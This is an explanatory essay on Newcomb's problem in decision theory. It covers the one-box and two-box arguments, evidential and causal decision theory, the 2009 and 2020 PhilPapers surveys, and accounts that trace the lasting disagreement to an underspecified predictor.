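# Why experts still disagree about Newcomb's problem

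## Newcomb's problem and the two arguments about it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose when they are unsure of the outcome. A player chooses whether to take one box or two, after someone has predicted the choice and set the boxes' contents accordingly. Two rules that seem indisputable in everyday cases lead to opposite choices here. One is to choose the option with the best result on average, and the other is to choose an option that does better than the alternative whatever the state of the world. Philosophers have disagreed about the problem since Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and they also disagree about why the dispute has lasted.

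### The set-up and where it came from

In Newcomb's problem, a player faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or both boxes, which they call two-boxing. Before the choice, a predictor with an excellent record forecast what the player would do. The million went into the opaque box if the predictor expected one-boxing; otherwise the box stayed empty. Nobody changes the contents after that, and the player knows all of this except the forecast.

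| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's original both boxes were opaque. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make the $1,000 box transparent because this is easier to explain and leaves the structure unchanged. Tossing a coin does not help the player, since a predictor who expects a random choice leaves the opaque box empty. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states several further conditions, some of which other authors seldom state. The player has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, can still reach a new conclusion in that time, plays only once, and cares only about the money, with each dollar counting as much as the one before.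 Counting each dollar equally is only a convenience, since one could adjust the sums to keep the same ratios of value for a player who cares less about a second half-million than the first.

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. Nozick heard it at a cocktail party from a friend of Newcomb's at Princeton, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), written just after Nozick's death. Nozick discussed it in his dissertation and then in his 1969 article "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which prompted many papers by other philosophers. The problem reached a much larger public in July 1973, when Martin Gardner devoted his *Scientific American* column to it. Readers sent in hundreds of pages of letters. Gardner passed them to Nozick, whose comments make up most of Gardner's March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's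 problem*.

### The argument for one box

The one-boxer asks how much money to expect from each choice, given that one makes it. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Then:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

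The gap is so wide that the predictor's accuracy could fall a long way without closing it. At 90 per cent, the figure that Schmidtz and Wright use, one box is still worth $900,000 and two boxes $101,000. To find where the advantage disappears, write r for the probability that the forecast is right. One-boxing has the higher expected value when

1,000,000r > 1,000r + 1,001,000(1 − r)

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r, so the condition becomes 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, or r > 0.5005. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out this number and, as Nozick reported, saw no problem left to discuss.

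The accuracy has to hold for each kind of player separately, though, so an overall success rate can mislead. Slate points out that Gardner's readers favoured one box by about five to two, so anybody could have predicted their choices with better than 70 per cent accuracy by forecasting "one box" every time. Such a predictor would fill the opaque box for everyone, and a player who knew this would take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. If r₁ is the predictor's accuracy about one-boxers and r₂ its accuracy about two-boxers, the same algebra as before gives the condition r₁ + r₂ > 1.001. This predictor scores 1 on one-boxers and 0 on two-boxers, so its total of 1 falls just short. The argument for one box requires the forecast to vary with the choice, even if only slightly.

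*Newcomb's problem*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, illustrates the argument for one-boxing with a bystander who has watched thousands of games and now takes bets on the next. The bystander would sensibly bet that the player will do better by one-boxing than by two-boxing. The player has the same evidence, so if the bystander's belief is reasonable, why is it not reasonable for the player to share it and act on it?

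Two-boxers agree with one-boxers about the odds and about who ends up rich. They fully expect to leave with $1,000, and they take both boxes anyway. Nozick stressed that they do not claim to be able to outwit the predictor, because many letters had accused them of it.

### The argument for two boxes

When the player chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not. Let q be the probability that it is there, whatever the player takes q to be. Taking the opaque box alone is then worth q × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth

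q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The difference is $1,000 for every value of q from 0 to 1. The player doesn't need to estimate q, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, which decision theorists call dominance.

A variation shows the force of the argument for taking both boxes. The back of the opaque box is made of glass, and a friend of the player has looked inside. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or an empty box, the friend wants the player to take both boxes. Schmidtz and Wright, who would one-box if all they knew were the average winnings of each group, say that they would switch to two boxes if they could see inside. This kind of one-boxer is in an awkward position, because seeing either the money or an empty box would change their mind.

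Everyone in the debate accepts that dominance needs a restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he should not study for an exam because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. His reasoning is bad because studying makes passing more likely. Dominance applies only when the columns of the table are independent of the choice, and the two sides disagree about what kind of independence is required.

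Many of Gardner's correspondents held that dominance requires probabilistic independence, meaning that each column has the same probability whichever option one takes. The exam does not meet this condition, and neither does Newcomb's problem, where a full box is very likely given one-boxing and very unlikely given two-boxing. On this view dominance does not apply to the boxes, and one should choose by expected value. Nozick had proposed this rule in 1969 and then rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S carried a gene for a disease that kills painfully in one's thirties, and the gene also inclines people towards scholarship. T did not carry it. The man somewhat prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but choosing it would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason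 that the man should therefore play baseball. Who his father is was settled long ago, and playing baseball would not improve his chances of survival. Nozick concluded that the independence that matters is causal, so dominance applies whenever the choice does not influence which column is actual, even if the choice is evidence about it.

Nozick admitted in a note to the original article that the example is flawed. The man can already infer from his preference for scholarship most of what his choice could reveal about the gene, so choosing baseball because of the odds should hardly reassure him. In Newcomb's problem, the choice itself provides the evidence about the prediction. Nozick also warned against relying too heavily on such parallels. Whatever makes one case easy and another hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who uses a clear case as a guide to an unclear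 one should explain why the second is less clear. He thought one-boxers needed to give the same explanation. One of Gardner's readers, for example, had simply declared the problem equivalent to a game in which the player moves first and openly.

There is another way for a one-boxer to resist dominance, which is to draw up the table differently. Schmidtz and Wright set this second table beside the first:

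| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the redrawn table, neither row is better in both columns, and the probability of each column is the same whichever option the player takes. The first column is very probable, so taking one box looks clearly right. A two-boxer will reply that the player's choice now affects which column is the actual one. If the box is already full, for example, taking it alone makes the forecast right and taking both makes it wrong. The first table is therefore the proper one by the causal test and the second by the probabilistic test, so redrawing the table only shifts the disagreement to which test to use.

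### Evidential and causal decision theory

Each argument belongs to a general theory of rational choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good the outcome is expected to be, given that the act is done. Its formula is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here A is an act and S is a possible state of the world, such as the opaque box being full. The conditional probability P(S | A) is how likely the agent thinks S is, assuming that A is done. The utility u(A, S) is the value of doing A when S is the actual state, and Σ means adding up the results over all the states. For one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.99, P(full | one box) is 0.99, and the formula gives the $990,000 calculated earlier.

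Richard Jeffrey had published a theory of this form in 1965. In Leonard Savage's older framework, as Schmidtz and Wright explain, probabilities belonged to the columns of the table and could not differ from row to row, so Savage's theory could not directly represent a student whose studying improves his chances. Jeffrey solved this problem by using conditional probabilities. Nozick's article showed a weakness in that solution, since a conditional probability can be high even when the act does nothing to bring the state about.

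Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it can be expected to bring about. In the version that David Lewis gave it, the formula is

U(A) = Σ C(K) × u(A, K)

K is a causal set-up that the agent might be in, which Lewis calls a dependency hypothesis. It fully specifies what would result from each available act. C(K) is the agent's degree of belief that K is the actual set-up, and u(A, K) is the value of doing A if it is. Newcomb's problem has two such set-ups. If the opaque box is full, one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If it is empty, one-boxing would yield nothing and two-boxing $1,000. With q as the degree of belief that the box is full, U(one box) is q × $1,000,000, and U(two boxes) is $1,000 more whatever the value of q, as in the dominance argument.

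The important difference between the two formulas is that EDT weights the states by probabilities conditional on the act, while CDT weights the set-ups by unconditional probabilities. Lewis, whom Neal quotes, considered it essential to use C(K) and not C(K | A). A one-boxer will ask why a player who is about to choose should set aside such good evidence about the contents of the box. Causal theorists answer that evidence about something the player cannot influence gives no reason to prefer one act to another.

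CDT took shape between 1978 and 1981, largely in answer to Nozick's article. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had sketched the idea in a letter of 1972, which stayed out of print until 1981. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978 with the help of counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if one did a certain thing. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives their formula as

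U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × D(S)

where A □→ S means "if the agent were to do A, S would be the case" and D(S) is the desirability of S. Gibbard and Harper count a state as causally independent of the choice between two acts when it would obtain given the one act if and only if it would obtain given the other. The fullness of the opaque box passes this test, provided one agrees that it would have been just as full had the player chosen otherwise. Lewis (1981), in *Causal decision theory*, added his own version and argued that the rival versions had more in common than appeared. On a few assumptions, his formula and the counterfactual one assign every act the same value.

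Statisticians can state the contrast with less apparatus. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines the evidential agent as one who maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among people who in fact do a, and the causal agent as one who maximises E(U(a)), the average utility there would be if an outside intervention set everyone's act to a. Among players of Newcomb's game, the first average is far higher for taking one box, while the second is $1,000 higher for taking both, if the intervention comes after the predictor has left. The economist William Bamberger made much the same distinction in his 1973 letter to Gardner. He wrote that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people rather than the alternatives open to a single person. Nozick singled the letter out because hardly any other two-boxer had tried to say where the opposing argument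 went wrong. But he did not think it settled the matter, because the dispute is about which probabilities a single person should use.

### One-boxers who are not evidential theorists

A one-boxer is anyone who thinks you should take only one box, and people hold that view for several reasons. EDT ordinarily recommends one box and CDT ordinarily recommends two, but a one-boxer need not be an evidential decision theorist.

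Some arguments for one-boxing use CDT itself. If the player's choice could cause the earlier forecast, as several of Gardner's correspondents were willing to suppose, then it would influence the contents of the opaque box, and a causal theorist would take that box alone. Neal reaches the same conclusion without backward causation. He argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the player's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness (roughly, the view that the right pattern of processing is enough for a mind) the simulated player would also be conscious and unable to tell that it was not the original. Anyone facing the boxes might then be the simulation, whose choice affects whether the million goes in. On Neal's analysis, CDT recommends one box in that case and two boxes against an ordinary predictor who works from statistical patterns. Schmidtz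 and Wright are more cautious, but their reasoning is also broadly causal. They would two-box if they knew that their choice had no bearing on the contents, and one-box if they could not rule out that it did.

Other theories recommend taking one box without being evidential or causal in the usual sense. One is functional decision theory, which tells agents to choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. It belongs to a family of "logical" decision theories. According to the page *Newcomb's Problem* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, these theories recommend one box because the output of the player's decision procedure affects both the prediction and the choice. Nozick eventually gave some weight to both of the original arguments, so his answer depended on the amounts of money in the boxes.

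Evidential theorists do not always take one box, either. They take both when the predictor's accuracy is below 0.5005, and also when they can see what the boxes contain, because their choice then gives them no new evidence about the contents. The number of one-boxers is therefore a poor guide to how many people accept EDT.

### An answer that seems obvious to both sides

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students before he published it. He reported in 1969 that almost all of them found it perfectly clear what one should do, but that they divided almost evenly over the answer, with "large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". He gave no figures, and the friends and students of a Harvard philosopher are not a random sample. Gardner's readers divided less evenly. Of the first 148 who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the opaque box, 37 would take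 both, and 22 proposed to cheat or rejected the conditions of the problem. Because these readers chose to write to the magazine, their answers do not refute Nozick's impression, but they do suggest that the even split was particular to the people he asked.

The confidence is harder to explain away. Asimov, one of the 37, said he would take both boxes "without hesitation", as a vote for free will, and added that he would not recognise a one-boxer as human. Nozick was less sure. He had thought about the problem on and off for five years, then published it in the hope that someone else would solve it and he could stop thinking about it. After more than 650 pages of letters, he reported that they had only started him thinking about it again.

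## How opinion has divided since 1969

The two men who made the problem known disagreed about it. *Newcomb's problem*, a page on the website Creature and Creator, records that William Newcomb favoured taking one box, while Nozick concluded in 1969 that one should take both. For the next forty years, most evidence of other philosophers' answers was anecdotal, such as Nozick's impression that his friends and students were evenly split.

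### The 2009 survey

In late 2009 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed their profession on 30 questions, including one on Newcomb's problem. They explain in *What do philosophers believe?* (2014) that philosophers often rely on guesses about their colleagues' views, and that a wrong guess weakens an article built on it. The main group was 931 faculty members from 99 departments in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Bourget and Chalmers reported the answers of students and other participants separately.

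Respondents could accept an answer or lean toward it, and the percentages below combine the two. The faculty figures come from *Preliminary Survey results* on PhilPapers, the online index of philosophical writing that ran the survey. Specialists are faculty members who listed decision theory as an area of specialisation.

| Group in 2009 | One box | Two boxes | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faculty (931) | 198 (21.3%) | 292 (31.4%) | 441 (47.4%) |
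| Specialists (31) | 8 (25.8%) | 19 (61.3%) | 4 (12.9%) |
| Undergraduates (217) | 40 (18.4%) | 35 (16.1%) | 142 (65.4%) |

The "other" column includes everyone who did not know the problem well enough to answer. Of all 3,226 people who took the survey, including students, 1,254 said they were not familiar enough with the problem.

This makes the difference between specialists and their colleagues look larger than it was. Two-boxing seems to be about twice as common among specialists, but part of the reason is that specialists were much more likely to choose a side. Among those who did choose in 2009, 60 per cent of the faculty (292 of 490) and 70 per cent of the specialists (19 of 27) took two boxes. If the specialists had divided in the same way as the other faculty, about 16 of the 27 would have taken two boxes, so the evidence that they leaned further towards two-boxing than other philosophers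 is a difference of about three people.

The undergraduates favoured one box by 40 to 35. That margin is too small to show that students prefer one box, but the near-even split resembles what Nozick had reported about his own students.

The wording of the question limits what one can learn from these numbers. It read "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" and did not describe the case, although the survey's question about the trolley problem included a short description. Respondents had to remember the set-up, including how accurate the predictor is and how the predictor works. Some people's answers depend on such details. Slate's writer, for example, would take both boxes against a human predictor who relied on statistics about different kinds of people, but would probably take one box against a genie, a god or a real clairvoyant. Several of Gardner's correspondents said their choice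 would depend on whether the prediction came before or after they had begun to think about the problem. The survey also did not ask respondents for their reasons.

### The 2020 survey

Bourget and Chalmers ran a second survey in October and November 2020, inviting a much wider group of 7,685 philosophers. They were the regular faculty of philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries, and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey.

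*Survey Results*, published on PhilPapers' sister site PhilPeople, shows that 714 of the 1,785 respondents (40 per cent) skipped Newcomb's problem or said they were insufficiently familiar with it, the highest share for any of the survey's 40 main questions. The 2020 percentages exclude them. In the table, "comparable departments" are 100 departments similar to those in the 2009 survey.

| Group in 2020 | One box | Two boxes | Lead for two boxes |
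|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers (1,071) | 31.2% | 39.0% | 7.8 points |
| All specialists (48) | 21% | 73% | 52 points |
| Philosophers at comparable departments (470) | 28% | 43% | 15 points |
| Specialists at comparable departments (22) | 23% | 73% | 50 points |

This survey provides much stronger evidence about specialists than the 2009 one. The percentages correspond to 35 two-boxers and 10 one-boxers among the 48 specialists. About 54 per cent of the other philosophers who chose a side were two-boxers. At that rate, about 24 of the 45 specialists who chose a side would have been two-boxers, 11 fewer than the actual number. Newcomb's problem was one of the questions on which specialists differed most from other philosophers, although the gap was far smaller than the one over the existence of God. Among those who took a side on that question, 78 per cent of specialists in the philosophy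 of religion were theists, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers.

These figures do not show whether studying decision theory turns people into two-boxers or whether two-boxers are more likely to take up decision theory. Philosophers outside the specialism are close to evenly divided, and fewer than two in five of those who answered the question chose two boxes, so "most philosophers two-box" is a poor summary of the results.

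Since more than three-quarters of the people invited did not complete the survey, the respondents might also be unrepresentative. Philosophers who work in metaphysics and epistemology were about one and a half times as common among respondents as in the profession. Bourget and Chalmers adjusted for this by giving more weight to the under-represented areas of philosophy and to the under-represented gender. As a share of all 1,785 respondents, one-boxing fell from 18.7 to 17.4 per cent and two-boxing from 23.4 to 21.2 per cent, so the balance between the two answers hardly changed. The adjustment could not correct for unmeasured differences, such as whether people with firm opinions were more willing to answer surveys.

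### Comparing the two years

The headline figures for one-boxing, 21.3 per cent in 2009 and 31.2 per cent in 2020, are not directly comparable, because the 2009 percentages count people who were unfamiliar with the problem and the 2020 percentages do not. Including those people in the 2020 figures lowers one-boxing to 18.7 per cent, which suggests a fall instead of a ten-point rise. That comparison is also unsound, because the 2020 survey reached many departments of a kind that the first survey had left out. Respondents in 2020 could also endorse several answers at once more easily, although only about half a dozen did so on this question.

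PhilPeople therefore offers a separate comparison between the 99 departments of 2009 and the 100 comparable ones of 2020, chosen largely by their rankings in both years. It leaves out anyone who endorsed more than one answer. People who skipped the question or did not know the problem count as "other" in both years.

| Comparable departments | One box | Two boxes | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.3% |
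| 2020 | 20.1% | 31.2% | 48.7% |

PhilPeople measures change by what it calls swing. One first takes the percentage for an answer and subtracts the average of the percentages for all the proper answers to that question. For two-boxing in 2009 this gives

31.4 − (31.4 + 21.3) / 2 = 5.05

and for 2020

31.2 − (31.2 + 20.1) / 2 = 5.55

The swing, meaning the difference between the two results, was half a point towards two boxes. The largest swing on any question was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standards for the word "knows" stay the same in every context. So at departments of this kind, the balance of opinion on Newcomb's problem barely changed in eleven years, though individual changes of mind in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

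The surveys cover only the most recent part of the dispute. Nobody asked a comparable group of philosophers in 1975 or 1990, so opinion in the profession may have shifted before 2009 without any survey measuring the change.

### How many philosophers reject the question

Some philosophers think that neither answer is correct, or that the problem is too badly described to have one. Respondents to the 2009 PhilPapers survey could say that there was no fact of the matter, that the question was too unclear to answer, or that they were undecided. They could also accept both answers, reject both, or propose another. The main tables group all these replies under "other", together with those of people who had never studied the problem, so the 47.4 per cent of faculty in that column does not show how many think the problem has no correct answer.

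More detailed figures for two small groups suggest that sceptics are rare. Of the 217 undergraduates in 2009, 114 were unfamiliar with the problem and 13 skipped it, which leaves 90. Of those, 75 chose a side, nine were undecided, two accepted an intermediate view, two rejected both answers, and two said there was no fact of the matter. These add up to 90, so none can have chosen "too unclear to answer".

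The other group is the 22 specialists at comparable departments in 2020. Five endorsed one box and 16 endorsed two, including one person who endorsed both and is counted twice. Two more were undecided. That accounts for all 22, so none said that the question was too unclear or that there was no fact of the matter. Specialists were willing to give such answers elsewhere. Two of the 12 who answered whether a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital copy said that there was no fact of the matter.

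Twenty-two specialists is a small group, and a philosopher who thought the central puzzle of decision theory had no answer might well work on something else. Still, anyone who argues that there is no correct answer has to accept that almost none of these specialists agreed.

### What readers' polls can show

The oldest count is of the letters to *Scientific American*, and later writers have not always reported it correctly. Nozick's own breakdown of the first 148, in Gardner's column of March 1974, divides the 22 readers who did not choose between the boxes into three groups:

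| Reader's answer | Letters |
|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 89 |
| Take both boxes | 37 |
| Cheat in some way | 5 |
| The conditions are impossible or inconsistent | 13 |
| The predictor cannot exist, because supposing that he does leads to a contradiction | 4 |

Nozick put the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers at about 2.5 to one, and the exact figure is 2.4. The Creature and Creator page has the right totals but gives the ratio as approximately 3 to 2, which would mean about 76 one-boxers and 50 two-boxers.

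Since these readers chose to write in, the ratio may be misleading. One-boxers, for instance, might have been more eager to write because they thought they had found a simple solution. The readers had also seen both arguments before they replied, so their letters are a poor guide to how people react to the problem on its own.

Such a poll can still show that two-boxing has supporters outside the profession, since 37 of the 126 readers who chose a side (29 per cent) would take both boxes. Seventeen of the 148 refused to accept the problem as stated, a larger share than among the specialists surveyed in 2020. Later polls of people outside academic philosophy have also mostly favoured one box, and the largest were the closest to an even split. Controlled experiments, in which the researchers choose the participants and check what they have understood, are better evidence about people without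 philosophical training.

### What an explanation has to account for

Nozick's remark that almost everyone found the answer obvious is probably too strong in general. Among the undergraduates of 2009, 18 of the 40 one-boxers and 17 of the 35 two-boxers accepted their answer outright, and the rest only leaned towards it. The two sides were about equally confident. Specialists, who know the opposing arguments best, mostly take a side too. Only two of the 22 at comparable departments called themselves undecided.

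William Riker, a political scientist, wrote to Gardner suggesting that people choose differently in Newcomb's problem merely because they place different values on sums of money. Nozick replied that a one-boxer and a two-boxer might make exactly the same choices among ordinary gambles, where such a difference would show.

If two-boxers chose by expected value, as one-boxers do, they would need a strange attitude to money. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 times in 100, and that $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 are worth practically the same to them. Let the value of a million be 1, the value of nothing be 0, and the value of $1,000 be t. One-boxing is then worth 0.99, and two-boxing is worth 0.99t + 0.01. Two-boxing is better only if t is greater than about 0.99, so these two-boxers would have to value $1,000 almost as highly as a million. Real two-boxers value the million as much as anyone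 does. Several who wrote to Gardner complained that rational people would end up worse off than irrational ones, but they kept to their answer.

An explanation of why the dispute has lasted should therefore fit four facts:

- The split has persisted, and at comparable departments it was almost the same in 2020 as in 2009.
- Specialists favour two boxes by a wide margin, but between a fifth and a quarter of them favour one.
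- Many people on each side are confident, including people who know the opposing argument well.
- The two sides agree about the payoffs and about who is likely to leave with the million, and this agreement does not settle what to do.

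## The explanation from an unclear or badly specified problem

One-boxers and two-boxers may disagree because they have different cases in mind. Nozick's description gives the predictor an excellent record without explaining how the predictor achieves it, so readers have to supply their own explanation. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, whom Neal quotes, distinguished two possibilities. If the predictor is an excellent judge of character who works from facts such as a player's gender and background, they thought, the player has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. If the predictor has supernatural powers, it is much less clear that the player cannot affect what is in the box.

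If one-boxers tend to picture the predictor as something supernatural and two-boxers tend to picture it as a judge of character, both could be right about the case they have in mind, and each would find the other's answer silly. This would explain why both sides are so confident and why arguing has changed the balance of opinion so little.

### What it means for the predictor to be accurate

Even the word "accurate" has more than one meaning. In 1975 the philosopher Isaac Levi took it to mean only that most forecasts are right, and argued, as Neal reports, that the problem then has no determinate solution. In an invented example, 1,000 people play, of whom 950 take both boxes and 50 take one, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for all of them. The predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, yet every opaque box is empty, so the one-boxers get no money.

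The same 1,000 choices and the same 50 mistakes are also compatible with very different results:

| Who the 50 mistakes are about | One-boxers who find the million | Two-boxers who find the million | Average for one box | Average for two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 one-boxers | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 10 one-boxers, 40 two-boxers | 40 of 50 | 40 of 950 | $800,000 | $43,105 |
| 50 two-boxers | 50 of 50 | 50 of 950 | $1,000,000 | $53,632 |

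A player who knows only that the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time cannot tell which row applies. Robert Stalnaker, who had sketched the idea behind CDT in 1972, took accuracy to mean this overall rate when he first came across the problem. He recalled thinking that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could always forecast two-boxing and be right about 90 per cent of the time. He later realised he had been wrong about how people choose.

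Levi showed that a careless description leaves out a number that EDT needs. But we can supply it in one sentence, by stating that the predictor is right equally often about people who take one box and people who take two. Causal theorists never needed the number, since they recommend taking both boxes in every row of the table.

David Wolpert and Gregory Benford found a different ambiguity in 2011. On one reading, the forecast varies with the choice, as the argument for taking one box requires. On the other, the forecast and the choice are probabilistically independent, so the million is equally likely to be there whatever the player does. Neal objects that independence removes the problem's defining feature, which is that the predictor has some skill. The second reading also misdescribes two-boxers, who expect to leave with $1,000. If they believed in independence, they would expect to find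 the million as often after taking both boxes as after taking one.

Authors also differ over how accurate the predictor is. Nozick wrote in 1969 that the predictor must be almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the probability were only 0.6. Neal thinks many people would still take one box at 0.6, as EDT recommends. Many later authors use 90 per cent. According to Wolpert and Benford, Newcomb did not insist on a perfect predictor.

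### Whether any situation fits the description

In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie went further, claiming that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies everything one would naturally take the description to require. If he is right, anyone who tries to imagine the case has to drop part of it. Tacitly, one-boxers might keep the accurate predictor but let the choice influence what is in the box, while two-boxers might keep the contents fixed but stop trusting the predictor.

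However, neither side has to reason like this. Two-boxers still trust the predictor, so they expect the opaque box to be empty. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, takes one box because the choice is a symptom of what the box contains, and it need not cause the contents to be a symptom of them. He agrees that the case is science fiction, which "never has faced and never will face any real person", but still thinks it has an answer.

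Several philosophers had proposed everyday situations with the same structure as Newcomb's problem, but José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2018 that none of them was genuine. The usual difficulty is that people know too much about themselves, as the son does in Nozick's story of the two possible fathers. If a hidden cause works through people's beliefs and desires, and they are aware of those, they learn nothing more about the cause from their choice, and EDT and CDT recommend the same choice. Bermúdez challenged defenders of the problem to describe one case in full and explain how a rational person in it could have the probabilities that make EDT recommend taking one box. According to Jack Spencer's review of *Newcomb's problem*, the 2018 essay collection edited by Ahmed, Bermúdez thinks an ideal agent could not face such a case.

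### A predictor whom somebody could employ today

Neal thinks the dispute has lasted so long because people have failed to think about the problem in concrete terms. He describes a predictor who would need a lot of money and few scruples, but no new technology. This predictor sorts players by ordinary attributes, such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Groups of people differ in most of their habits, so they presumably also differ in how often they take one box.

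The predictor runs trial games to find out how each group chooses. The people in the trials have to believe that the predictor is already accurate, so the predictor fakes some evidence. If the results would not support the claimed accuracy, the predictor claims a lower accuracy to a new set of people, and repeats this until the claim matches the results. Later players can then have true evidence of the predictor's accuracy.

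One of Neal's examples has two groups. For 1,000 players, the numbers are:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (800 players) | 40 | 760 |
| Group B (200 players) | 110 | 90 |
| Total | 150 | 850 |

If the predictor forecasts two-boxing for all of group A and one-boxing for all of group B, the forecast is right for 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73 per cent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89 per cent). The predictor can make both figures 77 per cent by also forecasting one-boxing for a random 13.9 per cent of group A. At that accuracy, taking one box has an expected value of $770,000 and taking both has an expected value of $231,000, so EDT recommends one box.

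This fails if players know both the rule and which group they are in. A member of group B would then know that the opaque box was full, and a member of group A would know that it had a 13.9 per cent chance of being full, whether they took one box or two. Their choice would give them no further evidence, so EDT, like CDT, would recommend taking both boxes. But for players who do not know their group, taking one box is evidence of being in group B, because most one-boxers are, and those who take one box have a 77 per cent chance of finding the million.

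Neal therefore requires that, given a player's choice, nothing the player knows about themselves, including how their deliberation is going, should change the probability that the forecast is right. In one of his examples, the condition fails badly: the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time, yet a two-boxer in the smaller group who has strong expectations about how each group chooses should think there is only a 29 per cent chance that the forecast was right. He admits that real players' private knowledge makes the condition hard to guarantee, but he thinks it is enough that we can imagine a case that meets it without magic.

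Published versions of the problem sometimes break this condition by accident. In a short story, Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) make fun of a game-show contestant who takes both boxes and wins $1,000. The show's oracle asks her only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and her classmates have just scoffed at somebody for taking one box. As Neal points out, she could have worked out before choosing that the opaque box was empty, so even under EDT she should have taken both.

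### A predictor who simulates the player

Neal thinks a predictor using statistics about groups could never be right 9,999 times in 10,000, because a player's choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. Only the kind of simulation described earlier could be that accurate, and if a functionalist view of consciousness is right, players could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation.

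Suppose that a player thinks the two equally likely and, if simulated, would still want the original to get the money. For the original, taking one box instead of two loses $1,000. For the simulation, it puts $1,000,000 in the original's opaque box. The advantage of one-boxing according to CDT is

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

and it does not depend on how accurate the predictor is. By the same reasoning, CDT favours one box whenever the player's probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, so a slight suspicion would be enough.

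The explanation from different problems is most persuasive here. If the simulation argument works, people who picture a nearly perfect predictor are right to take one box, people who picture a statistician are right to take two, and both answers follow from CDT. But the argument relies on assumptions that many two-boxers could reject. Players who believe that no simulation could be conscious can be sure that they are the original, so CDT recommends that they take both boxes. CDT also recommends both boxes to players who would not care, if simulated, what happened to the original, because their choice matters to them only if they are the original. Neal concedes that players who are unsure whether they are simulations may not count as facing Newcomb's problem, because they do not know that the box was filled before they chose. If so, he thinks, a Newcomb problem cannot have a nearly perfect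 predictor.

David Lewis wrote in 1979 that simulation was the best possible method of prediction, and he imagined an atom-for-atom copy of himself facing the boxes, but he still favored taking both. Neal finds it strange that Lewis did not ask whether he himself might be the copy.

### What a causal model adds

Sjölander also blames poor specification, both of the story and of the decision theories. He complains that decision theorists use different notations, leave parts of their models undefined, and claim that one theory does better than another without defining "better". He quotes Joyce's statement that he is "convinced that causal decision theory has it right here", and points out that Joyce gave no formal reason for it. He makes the same criticism of Levinstein and Soares, who took the opposite view.

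The measure he proposes is the average amount that players would win if a policymaker could make everyone follow a given theory. In his model, the player's act has no influence on the forecast, but the player's decision theory may have some, perhaps through eye movements or brain activity that the predictor observes. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. Under CDT each player gains x by taking the second box, but loses zΔ on average because the opaque box is empty more often. CDT does better only if

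Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001, so EDT makes people richer than CDT does if following CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the predictor used only height and birthplace, Δ would be zero, and people who follow CDT would get $1,000 more. If the predictor ran a perfect simulation, Δ would be 1, and people who follow EDT would get $999,000 more.

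Sjölander has found a real gap in the usual description of Newcomb's problem, which does not specify Δ. In the 2018 collection *Newcomb's problem*, Reuben Stern similarly argues that the right choice depends on how a causal diagram should represent the player's agency. But specifying Δ would not end the dispute, because two-boxers can agree that a policymaker should promote EDT when Δ is large and still maintain that a player who faces the boxes after the predictor has left should take both.

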